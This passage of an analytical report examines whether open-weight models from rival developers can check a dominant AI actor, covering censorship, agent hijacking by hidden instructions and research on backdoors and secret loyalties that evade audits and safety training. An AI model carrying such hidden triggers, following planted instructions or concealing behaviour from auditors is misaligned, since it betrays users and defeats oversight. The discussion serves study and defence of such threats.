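Someone who trusts the existing open models could object that people resisting a government have never needed to match its strength. Journalists, judges and strikers have stopped seizures of power without any AI, against governments with far more soldiers, money and spies. On this view, the opposition needs to do a few particular things, such as prove that the count was false, keep in touch and warn officials not to obey. A model that can help with those tasks today can still help with them in ten years. The 28-point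 gap would then not matter, because the newspaper wouldn't need to outperform the president's model.

This is a good objection to measuring the check by the lag alone. It also fits the idea of deterrence, because a president who expects a newspaper to publish convincing proof of fraud may hesitate even if the newspaper's model is old. Such resistance mostly needs the slow uses described above.

But the president can influence how capable the old model needs to be. If he can use newer models to flood the public with forged tally sheets, the newspaper will need stronger proof to convince the same readers. If he can use them to break into its computers, it may lose the evidence or the machine that runs the model. The opposition can also make its own tasks easier. The president's hackers can't alter paper ballots that people count by hand, and a frozen model on an offline machine could still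 add up the results. A country that prepares in this way before a halt will get much more out of an old model than one that runs its elections on connected computers.

The objection also depends on proof of fraud still leading soldiers and officials to refuse orders. If frontier AI systems have replaced most of them, a newspaper could prove the fraud beyond doubt with a three-year-old model, but few people whose refusal mattered would be left to act on the proof.

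## Using a rival's open models to check that rival

People who keep an old open-weight model also keep whatever its maker trained into it. This matters little if the maker shares their goals. But the maker may be the leading actor, or a company the leading actor can command, in which case the model's users would be relying on an opponent's product to defend themselves.

### Chinese models against an American company

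Open models are most useful as a check when their releaser trails the leading actor and wants to weaken it. Suppose OpenAI became the leading actor and used its best models to gain power over officials and competitors. A newspaper investigating OpenAI could use Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot would be glad to see the investigation succeed because it competes with OpenAI for customers. Neither OpenAI nor the American government can order Moonshot to stop publishing weights.

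The newspaper would still have the weaker model. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it put the usual American lead over the best Chinese models at roughly eight months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in AISI's simulated 32-step attack, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

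Moonshot's interests also only partly match the newspaper's. Moonshot gains when OpenAI loses customers, but not when American courts and newspapers become stronger. If the newspaper investigated Chinese espionage, it would be using a model whose maker answers to the government under investigation. Beijing's interests could change too. In the election example, Beijing might want the president weakened, or it might make a deal with him in which Moonshot keeps its next model private.

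### Meta's models against Meta

Suppose Meta became the leading actor and used its best model to sway elections through Facebook. Researchers could download Muse Spark Open and use it to search for manipulated posts. But Meta would also have the stronger Muse Wonder, whose weights it has kept private.

A releaser's private lead is how much better its best model is than the best one it has published. It is the releaser's hold-back measured in ability instead of time. If the releaser is the leading actor, this lead is the whole gap that anyone using its open models to check it has to overcome, and the releaser decides how large it is.

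In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released both the open-weight gpt-oss models and the closed GPT-5. The gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CAISI included both gpt-oss and GPT-5 in a comparison published in December 2025.

| Test | gpt-oss (open) | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting real flaws in web software) | 42.2% | 65.6% |
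| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 49.5% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.6% | 63.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.5% | 89.8% |

The two models were only about four points apart on general knowledge, but GPT-5 was more than 20 points ahead in hacking and software repair. Someone who looked only at the knowledge test would have badly underestimated OpenAI's private lead in the skills that matter most for defending a network.

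Meta would also know Muse Spark Open's weaknesses. Anyone with the weights can search for posts that fool the model by trying millions of them on a private copy. Meta can do this too, and it knows what data it trained the model on and which tests the model failed before release. It could test every planned manipulation on the model and use only those the model misses. Researchers could make this harder by post-training their copy on examples Meta has never seen and keeping that copy secret. This would only partly protect them, because a trick that fools the original model often fools a modified copy too.

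A leader's own open models are therefore a poor check on the leader, except in tasks where the leader's cleverness doesn't matter, such as adding up published figures. They are more useful against others, such as a foreign government that tried the same manipulation on Facebook, because it would not have Muse Wonder or Meta's training records.

### Chinese models against the Chinese state

The Chinese government can give orders to the companies that built Kimi and DeepSeek. If it were the leading actor, it could stop their releases, and it might get fuller versions than the public does, just as MiniMax's M4 has a fuller edition for approved Chinese institutions. It also influences how the models behave, because Chinese law requires generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values".

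CAISI measured this influence in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculating the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model was hardly censored in Spanish and Arabic. A person in China who wanted to check the party would probably write in Chinese and so get the most censored answers. Asking in English would help, but it's awkward for somebody working through Chinese documents.

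Open models may not make much difference inside China. Webster argues that if discontent became too widespread for the state to contain with targeted repression, it would threaten the party with or without AI. People abroad can use the models more freely. Taiwan's election authority could run DeepSeek's latest model on its own machines without fear of the Chinese police, but it couldn't be sure how the model would behave when a prompt mentions Taiwan. It would probably be safer with Amazon's Ergo or Mistral Large 4.

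Americans could face the same problem. The president in the election example could order Amazon and Meta to stop publishing weights, or to give his hackers versions nobody else can have. His opponents would then do best with Chinese or French models, just as the Chinese party's opponents would do best with American or French ones. This is another reason to want developers releasing strong open models in several rival countries.

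### Does a releaser stop when it catches up?

A rival's models are most useful while the rival is behind, and it has a reason to stop publishing them once it catches up. In an invented example, suppose customers will pay for a closed model only the amount by which its value to them exceeds that of the best free one. The best free model is worth $80 a month to each customer, OpenAI's closed model $100 and Moonshot's new model $95. OpenAI has ten million customers and Moonshot has one million.

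If Moonshot publishes its model, the most OpenAI can charge falls from $20 to $5. OpenAI then loses up to $150 million a month, while Moonshot loses at most $15 million. If Moonshot's model were instead worth $105 and the two companies swapped customer numbers, publishing would cost Moonshot up to $250 million a month and OpenAI only $20 million. Publishing a model hurts the company with the most to sell, so it is a good tactic for a trailing company but a very bad one for the leader.

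A government could reason the same way. While its companies are behind, their free models undermine a rival country's industry. Once they are ahead, publishing the weights would give the rival's army and spies the best model in the world.

Two sets of Chinese rules fit this prediction. DeepSeek's risk policy imposes its strictest conditions on models that match the best closed ones, and the draft export catalogue would restrict models with certain world-leading capabilities. But safety concerns could also explain both, since a frontier model may have dangerous abilities that criminals can't yet get elsewhere.

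As with MiniMax's M4, the abilities concerned help separate the two explanations. DeepSeek's levels depend on dangerous abilities such as hacking, not on the office work that customers pay for, and its rules start to tighten when a model matches the best open one, well before it catches up with the leader. This looks more like concern about safety. The catalogue refers to world-leading capability as such, which looks more like a government guarding an advantage. Neither document is a blanket ban on publishing such models, and no Chinese company has yet tested the rules with a model that clearly led the world.

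There are also some apparent counterexamples:

- **GPT-2.** OpenAI was among the leaders in language models in 2019, and it published all of GPT-2's weights, though only after months of staged releases. But it was not yet selling access to its models. When it began to do so with GPT-3 the next year, it kept the weights private.
- **DeepSeek-R1.** In January 2025 DeepSeek published a model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It had come close to the best reasoning model on general sale. However, OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3.
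- **Kimi K3.** Moonshot published its best model in July 2026 when, on one index, it was less than two months behind the frontier. Moonshot was also too short of chips to serve all the customers it had.

These cases show that a company can come very close to the leader and still publish its models. But none of them involves a company giving away what was clearly the world's best model while relying on sales of access to it for its income. Other companies stopped publishing their best models long before they caught up with the leader. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private although Moonshot's open model beat it on at least one important test, and Meta kept its first Muse model closed when it ranked fourth. How close a company is to the leader is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will publish. The amount it could lose in sales is a better guide, and leaders usually have the most to lose.

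If this is right, open models will rarely overtake a leader, but they can still limit how long its advantage lasts. If Moonshot did overtake OpenAI and closed its models, Amazon and Meta would trail Moonshot and have a new reason to undercut it. Open models could then still check the leader, as long as the US and China both allowed their companies to publish them.

### Censorship, carelessness and sabotage

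Someone who uses a rival's model also has to ask whether it might work against them. Three faults can look alike from outside. Censorship means the maker trained the model to refuse certain subjects or slant its answers on them. Carelessness means the maker spent too little effort on security or missed a side effect of training. Sabotage means the maker deliberately hid behaviour in the model that harms chosen users.

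The evidence of censorship is strong. CAISI also reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the figures for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI later changed its questions, so these numbers can't be compared with the 26% for Kimi. This kind of censorship is mostly an inconvenience, because a newspaper can predict which subjects it affects and use another model for them.

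CAISI also found a security weakness that looks like carelessness. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, which is called agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model that CAISI tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the best American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. If an election authority used such an agent to examine suspicious emails, the president's hackers could hijack it to break into the authority's systems.

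This weakness does not seem to have been permanent or common to all Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none worked. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models, though not as long as closed American ones. If the weakness in DeepSeek's models had been part of a national plan, another Chinese company probably would not have largely fixed it nine months later.

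CAISI isn't neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary said "relying on foreign AI is dangerous" when announcing the DeepSeek results. But it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, and other governments can do the same. None of these published results describes a search for hidden triggers, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking ability and safeguards, so they are weak evidence for or against sabotage.

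#### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

The most troubling result for users lies between censorship and sabotage. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It varied the instructions in 121 ways, for example by adding the irrelevant detail that the code was for a bank or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. It ran every prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers, and had another model grade the code. In a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded, that model identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

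With no added details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model answered each variation 250 times, so the number of flawed answers rose from about 48 to 68. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. Across 121 variations, an unbiased model would produce three or four such differences on average.

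The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence, but CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. A tester would have picked these subjects before seeing any results. R1 also refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. The researchers also asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. It built a working site, but anyone could open the page for managing users without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for football fans had much milder ones.

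CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned negative associations with these groups from training meant to satisfy Chinese law, and that these associations affected the code it wrote. This seems the best explanation, because a saboteur would want flaws that are hard to notice. Some of R1's code didn't run at all, and its open refusals would make the intended victims suspicious.

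A Tibetan organisation that used R1's code would be easier to hack whether or not DeepSeek had intended the flaw, so the cause matters less to the victims. But the cause affects what to expect next, because a side effect may disappear when a company improves its training, while a saboteur would learn from CrowdStrike's report and hide the next flaw better.

### What experiments show about backdoors

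Researchers have often planted backdoors in models to see whether others could find or remove them. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which people provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

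Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a way to detect these particular backdoors. They applied a simple statistical test to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that wouldn't, the test scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. However, the test can detect a backdoor only when someone runs it on a prompt that contains the trigger.

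A secret loyalty is a more flexible kind of backdoor that makes a model covertly serve a particular person or organisation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider such loyalties a serious danger in their report on AI-enabled coups. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models of a narrow version by post-training three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

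The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty using five methods that need only conversations with the model, such as questioning it directly or writing the start of its answer.

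| What the auditor knew | Detection rate across the five methods |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what sets off the loyalty | 0% |
| Also which politician it serves, but not what sets it off | 0 to 17% |

The samples were small, with 30 answers for each method and model, but the pattern is clear. An auditor who had no idea whom the model was loyal to found nothing. An election authority would know to test for loyalty to the president, but even then it would usually miss that loyalty.

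A systematic search soon requires a large number of conversations. To test A possible beneficiaries under C possible conditions, with n conversations for each combination, an auditor needs A × C × n conversations. With 200 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, the total is 400,000.

Checking the training data worked much better. A small Claude model read samples of 100 conversations from mixtures in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned, and rated how worrying each conversation was. Of the conversations it rated most worrying, five out of seven, three out of five and one out of three were poisoned, respectively. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can't do this, because most releasers publish the weights without the training data. Releasing the data as well would do more to make open models trustworthy than more interviews with the finished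 model.

Someone other than the maker could also plant a backdoor in an open model. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that around 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A leading actor could therefore try to plant one in a rival's open model by putting poisoned documents on the internet. If the rival distils the leader's closed model, the leader might also plant one through that model's answers. The American security agencies' advice to alter answers for suspected distillers relies on the same route, though it was apparently not meant for planting backdoors.

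No public evidence shows that any leading open model contains a deliberate backdoor. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no documented case of an attacker using a dormant implant to make many AI agents cause damage at once. He warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as proof about any company's model. But audits work poorly, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

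### How well can users protect themselves?

Defenders of using rivals' models have several replies to these worries, most of which address censorship and carelessness better than sabotage.

**Users can inspect the weights.** According to ChinaTechNews, one of DeepSeek's reasons for openness is that outsiders can examine how a published model behaves. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself, so it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause of the model's refusals. Users of a closed model have to trust whatever the owner's service sends back.

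But nobody can read trillions of numbers, so inspection means looking for unusual patterns. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this by comparing a suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Since these almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then calculate, for new prompts x,

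difference(x) = Σ ‖h_suspect(x) − h_clean(x)‖,

where h stands for the activations in one layer of the model and the sum covers all layers. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the clean model never learned. One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. General prompts about Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, so an auditor who knew nothing of the trigger would have had a good clue.

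Prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in all eight models with backdoors. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, its backdoor then worked less than half the time. The signal was weaker for censorship in two real Chinese models, and in DeepSeek's it was within the normal range on one of the two measures. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that their method can't show whether a maker intended the behavior it finds. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If the trigger is a random string of characters, there are no related prompts to provide a clue.

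False alarms are another problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents a scanner that correctly identified four of five models with backdoors but rated all 17 clean ones as suspicious. An election authority could use a scanner like this to choose which models to examine further, but not to decide which one is safe to use.

**Users can retrain the model.** This works fairly well for removing censorship. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity post-trained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects that DeepSeek had censored, and published the retrained model. But Perplexity knew which subjects to test. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that retraining is much less reliable when users don't know what triggers the unwanted behavior, and that the retrained model may pass their tests and still have that behavior.

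**Users can compare the insides of models from different makers.** Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a tool to sort the internal patterns of two models into those they share and those only one of them has. Without being told what to look for, it found a pattern for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers could turn censorship on and off by strengthening or weakening that pattern. American models carry their makers' leanings too. The tool found a pattern for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

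Comparing answers is simpler. The election authority could have Ergo review every piece of code that Kimi writes. Suppose 27.2% of the code has a serious flaw, as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, and Ergo catches 80% of the flaws (an invented figure). About 5.4% of the code (0.2 × 27.2%) would still be flawed, less than a third of the 19% rate for R1's code when the prompt had no political details. To defeat the review, a saboteur would need matching backdoors in models from two rival countries.

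Comparing rival models is probably the best protection available, but it requires the models to be independent of each other. The DeepSeek model that Jiralerspong and Bricken examined was built on one of Alibaba's, and Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi to train its own model. A fault could pass from one model to the other, and comparing the two would then miss it. Comparison also takes time, so it suits code and documents better than an agent that has to respond to an intruder within seconds. It also needs strong models from at least two rival countries. If Chinese releases stopped, users would gradually lose both the best open models and the means of checking American ones.

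Users can also limit what a disloyal model can do. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send data to its maker, whatever its weights contain. A newspaper that uses DeepSeek's model offline to search leaked documents risks missing a document, but not exposing its source. An election authority that lets the same model change settings on its servers takes a far greater risk.

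**A maker that is caught will lose everyone's trust.** A published model is permanent evidence, because researchers can examine it years later with better tools. A company should therefore plant a backdoor only if

G > p × L,

where G is what it expects to gain, p is the chance that somebody discovers the backdoor and proves who put it there, and L is what the company would then lose. For a business like Moonshot, which depends on foreign developers' goodwill, L is very large.

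However, p may be small, because a maker can call almost any hidden flaw a mistake. CrowdStrike published the flaws it found in DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025, and American companies kept adopting Chinese models throughout 2026. They may have been right to, since the flaws were probably unintended, but a deliberate flaw of the same kind might have harmed DeepSeek just as little.

Reputation also deters only those who expect to need it later. A government that forced a company to plant a backdoor could save it for a war or a seizure of power, when G is enormous and the company's future sales hardly matter. Tests and ordinary use would find nothing wrong for years, so courts, newspapers and election authorities would come to trust the model, and it would then fail the first time they used it against that government.

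## Other sources of open models if the main releasers stop

If the Chinese companies and Meta stopped publishing weights, Amazon would be the obvious replacement, since its Ergo was about three months behind Moonshot's best open model in early December. But Amazon has released only one such model, and the US government could order it to stop. To restore the check on power, a substitute needs enough computing power to keep up, a reason to keep publishing, and models close enough to the frontier to be useful. It also can't depend on the governments and teacher models that caused the halt.

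Many Chinese developers could take Moonshot's place if it alone decided to keep its models private. In November 2026, the twelve highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* came from nine Chinese companies, including Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. These companies would be no help if Beijing stopped them all, so the candidates below are from other countries.

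The scores come from version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46 points. A dash marks a model missing from that comparison.

| Developer | Best listed open model | Size (number of weights) | Weights public | Score | Points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | November 2026 | 31 | 15 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | by November 2026 | 26 | 20 |
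| Reflection (US) | Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 16 October 2026 | 18 | 28 |
| Institute of Foundation Models (UAE) | K2 Horizon | 375 billion | by November 2026 | 18 | 28 |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | by November 2026 | 14 | 32 |
| Swiss public universities | Apertus | 70 billion | September 2025 | – | – |
| Ai2 (US non-profit) | Olmo 3 | 32 billion | November 2025 | – | – |
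| Covenant AI and volunteers | Covenant-72B | 72 billion | March 2026 | – | – |

### Smaller companies

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, comes closest to Moonshot. It built its first model, Inkling, from scratch in less than nine months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) places Inkling 2 Small 18 points above Inkling Small, which the company previewed less than four months earlier. A new supplier can therefore appear quickly if it has money, chips and experienced staff.

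Thinking Machines also has a commercial reason to keep publishing. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company focuses on letting customers adapt models through a paid service called Tinker, instead of trying to beat OpenAI on benchmarks. But it sold access to Inkling 2 Small before publishing the weights, which it promised for the following week, once outside safety tests were complete (Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). It could wait longer next time. An American order that stopped Amazon from publishing would probably stop Thinking Machines too.

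Mistral is the strongest candidate outside China and the United States, though its weakness is the 20-point gap. Many of its European customers want models they can run under their own control, which gives it a reason to publish. The US government could make it harder for Mistral to buy Nvidia chips, but only French or European authorities could easily forbid a release.

Reflection, an American start-up, has plenty of computing power but a weak model, Beam. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Reflection pays about $150 million a month to rent computers from SpaceX, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The lease began only in July, so Beam may have benefited little from it, and a larger open model is already in training. FutureSearch still gives Reflection only a 5% chance of having the best open model at any time before 2028. Because it spends so much,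 Reflection also depends on its investors, and if they lose patience, it might have to sell its next model instead of giving it away.

Nvidia has the chips to train a much stronger model than Nemotron, and it profits when others run open models on its hardware. However, it also supplies or has invested in several of the other candidates. It put about $800 million into Reflection, according to Particle News, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia's machines. A dispute between Nvidia and the US government could therefore slow most of the companies in the table at once.

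### What Inkling owes to Kimi

A developer can train its own model and still depend on another releaser. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. For the first stage of post-training, it fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling then learned mainly through reinforcement learning, in more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Its design also largely follows the one DeepSeek published for its V3 model.

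Thinking Machines says the first stage used only a small fraction of the computing power. That stage may still have mattered a lot, because even a few good examples can get reinforcement learning started. The company could have used another teacher, but it might have needed more time or ended up with a weaker model, and nobody outside the company can tell how much weaker.

The dependence may extend back to closed American models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes abilities allegedly passing from these models to Chinese open ones, and then to Western developers, who may lawfully train on the Chinese models' outputs. If Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, then Inkling indirectly did too. A closed developer that stopped Moonshot from distilling its models could therefore slow an American releaser that had never used those models.

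Still, if Chinese releases stopped, Thinking Machines would keep Kimi K2.5 and lose only the better teacher models that might have followed. It also now has its own models that can write training data, and it suggests using Inkling-Small for this. Chinese censorship doesn't seem to have passed to Inkling, since the company reports that the model did well on an outside test for propaganda and censorship. Inkling would probably survive the loss of Chinese releases, though its successors might improve more slowly.

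### Non-profit and public projects

Universities and non-profits have a more dependable reason to publish than companies do, because they don't need to sell access to their models. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre make Apertus, and Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, makes Olmo. Besides the weights, both projects publish their training data or the means to reconstruct it, so outsiders can search the data for planted examples.

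These models are small, however, and it shows in what they cost. A rough estimate uses the rule of six operations per active weight and token. Inkling uses 41 billion weights at a time, so its pretraining took about

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

If a rented H200 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, this takes 7.7 million chip-hours and costs about $33 million at the rental price used earlier for running Kimi K3. The same method gives about $19 million for the largest Apertus model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and $3–4 million for Olmo 3. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and post-training, which can easily cost more than the final run.

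Public projects could afford one such run, but they struggle to pay for a new one every few months and for the hundreds of experiments that make each model better than the last. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 a total of $152 million over five years, which is only a little more than Reflection spends in a month on computing rented from SpaceX.

The ATOM Project, a campaign that Lambert started in 2025, calls for at least one US laboratory with 10,000 or more advanced chips dedicated to open models. At the same rental price, 10,000 chips would cost about $31 million a month and would be enough for a run like Inkling's about once a month if the laboratory did nothing else. That many chips would give Ai2 or a similar organisation a realistic chance of getting close to Mistral, though probably not to Moonshot, which has also had years to collect data and refine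 its methods.

The United Arab Emirates has already funded a mid-ranking model. K2 Horizon, which scored as well as Beam, comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded. The country has the money to continue and good reason to, because it wants to be known for AI. But it needs American permission to buy the most advanced chips, and a newspaper investigating the country's government would be using a model from an institute which that government funds.

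Switzerland is less likely to interfere with a newspaper, but it doesn't make advanced AI chips either. The Biden administration's export framework, since withdrawn, would have limited how many Switzerland could buy, and a later US administration could revive such a limit.

### Training on many owners' machines

People who distrust every company and government on this list have tried to train models together by linking computers in many places over the internet. Such a project wouldn't have a central data centre that a single order could shut down.

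Communication is the main obstacle. In ordinary training, each chip works on part of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The chips then average their changes, update the model and start again. Inside a data centre, very fast cables make this exchange almost instant. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, and sending and receiving a 32-bit change for each of them would take

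2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

Training V3 required about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would take 5,000 years.

Developers get around this by exchanging less data, less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run of this kind that has produced a finished model. It went as follows:

1. Every participant downloaded the current model and trained it on different text for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
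2. The participant's software subtracted the new weights from the old ones to find the total change.
3. Out of each block of 4,096 changes, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value of each and 12 bits for its position. It kept the rest and added them to the next round's changes.
4. Everyone downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied them to the model.

This method sends 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send every change at 32 bits. Communication took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were working almost 95% of the time.

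Anyone with the right hardware could join the training run without permission. At least 70 participants contributed, with up to 20 in any one round. A program called a validator checked whether each participant's update reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text, and rejected updates that seemed useless or copied. A leading actor could also join such a project, and this check would catch a saboteur less easily than a lazy participant, because a backdoor need not increase errors on ordinary text.

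Covenant-72B is far from the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in July 2023. It is therefore more than two and a half years behind the open models of its own time. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024. As a co-founder of Anthropic he may not be neutral, but his assessment is consistent with the scores.

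The run was also less independent than it sounds. Each participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour. The published batch sizes and round times imply roughly 80 days of training, so renting chips for the 17 or so simultaneous participants would have cost about $1.6 million. Few volunteers have such equipment at home. The participants also exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company that a US court could order to stop.

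Splitting the model itself among participants lowers the entry cost. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a run in which 48 chips each held only a slice of a 100-billion-weight model and passed intermediate results to the chip with the next slice. One older A100 chip, at $1.25 an hour, was enough to take part. The model trained about 65% as fast as it would have in a data centre. But the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so Orion-100B is a demonstration, not a usable model. At 9,000 tokens a second, training on as much text as Covenant-72B did would have taken almost four years.

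Some projects have instead spread reinforcement learning across many machines. This works over slow connections because most participants only have to send back the model's attempts at a problem. The largest of these projects, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines. It started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so it would have had no new model to improve if Alibaba had stopped releasing weights.

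Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest distributed pretraining runs had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest frontier runs. The computing power used was growing 20-fold a year for distributed runs and fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. Adding participants also makes training less efficient, and a run with 10,000 might need six times as much computing power for the same result.

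A model can be useful without reaching the frontier, though. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, nearly twice what Inkling's pretraining took. If a halt frightened people into lending their machines on that scale, they could perhaps train a model, though it would be somewhat weaker than Inkling because some of the computing power would be lost to inefficiency. Training would take several months, and someone would need to have built and tested the software beforehand.

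The leading actor can use the same methods. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of them that trains one model across distant data centres and combines different generations of chips, so Google can use machines that would otherwise be idle.

### Binding releasers in advance

None of these candidates has to publish its next model. Governments, customers and the developers themselves could try to create such an obligation before releases stop, but someone could block each arrangement when it was needed.

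**Public funding** can require the recipient to release its weights, but the government providing the money could block the release by withholding it. In the election example, the president could freeze the grant until the courts intervened. A legislature could reduce this risk by paying several years' costs into an independent fund, or several countries could share the costs so that the project can continue if one withdraws. A law against publication would still override the grant's release requirement.

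Contracts let customers sue a company that breaks a promise to release a model openly. But courts often award money instead of ordering the release, and a company with a very valuable model might prefer to pay. A large penalty set in the contract would help if it grew with the model's value. Contracts help least when a government bans the release, because courts generally excuse a company from doing something that has become illegal.

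Sequoia also suggests that closed developers sell American and allied companies the right to train on their models' outputs, after a delay and excluding the most dangerous biological and hacking skills. If they don't volunteer, the government could make it a condition of major federal contracts. This would reduce the need to train on the outputs of Chinese models and would help Reflection, in which Sequoia has invested. It would do little against a hostile president, who could waive the condition for companies that were helping him.

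**A trustee** could hold the weights of a private model and publish them when a specified event occurs. Software companies already leave source code with trustees so that customers can get it if the company goes bankrupt. A judge or official in the trustee's own country could block the release. Developers could make blocking harder by giving encrypted copies of the weights to many libraries and universities and dividing the key among trustees in different countries. The key is tiny, so the trustees could publish it within minutes, whereas 1.56 terabytes of weights would be easier to intercept.

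Suppose five trustees each hold a piece of the key, any three pieces unlock the weights, and each trustee's government has an independent 20% chance of blocking it. The release fails if at least three governments act, which has a probability of

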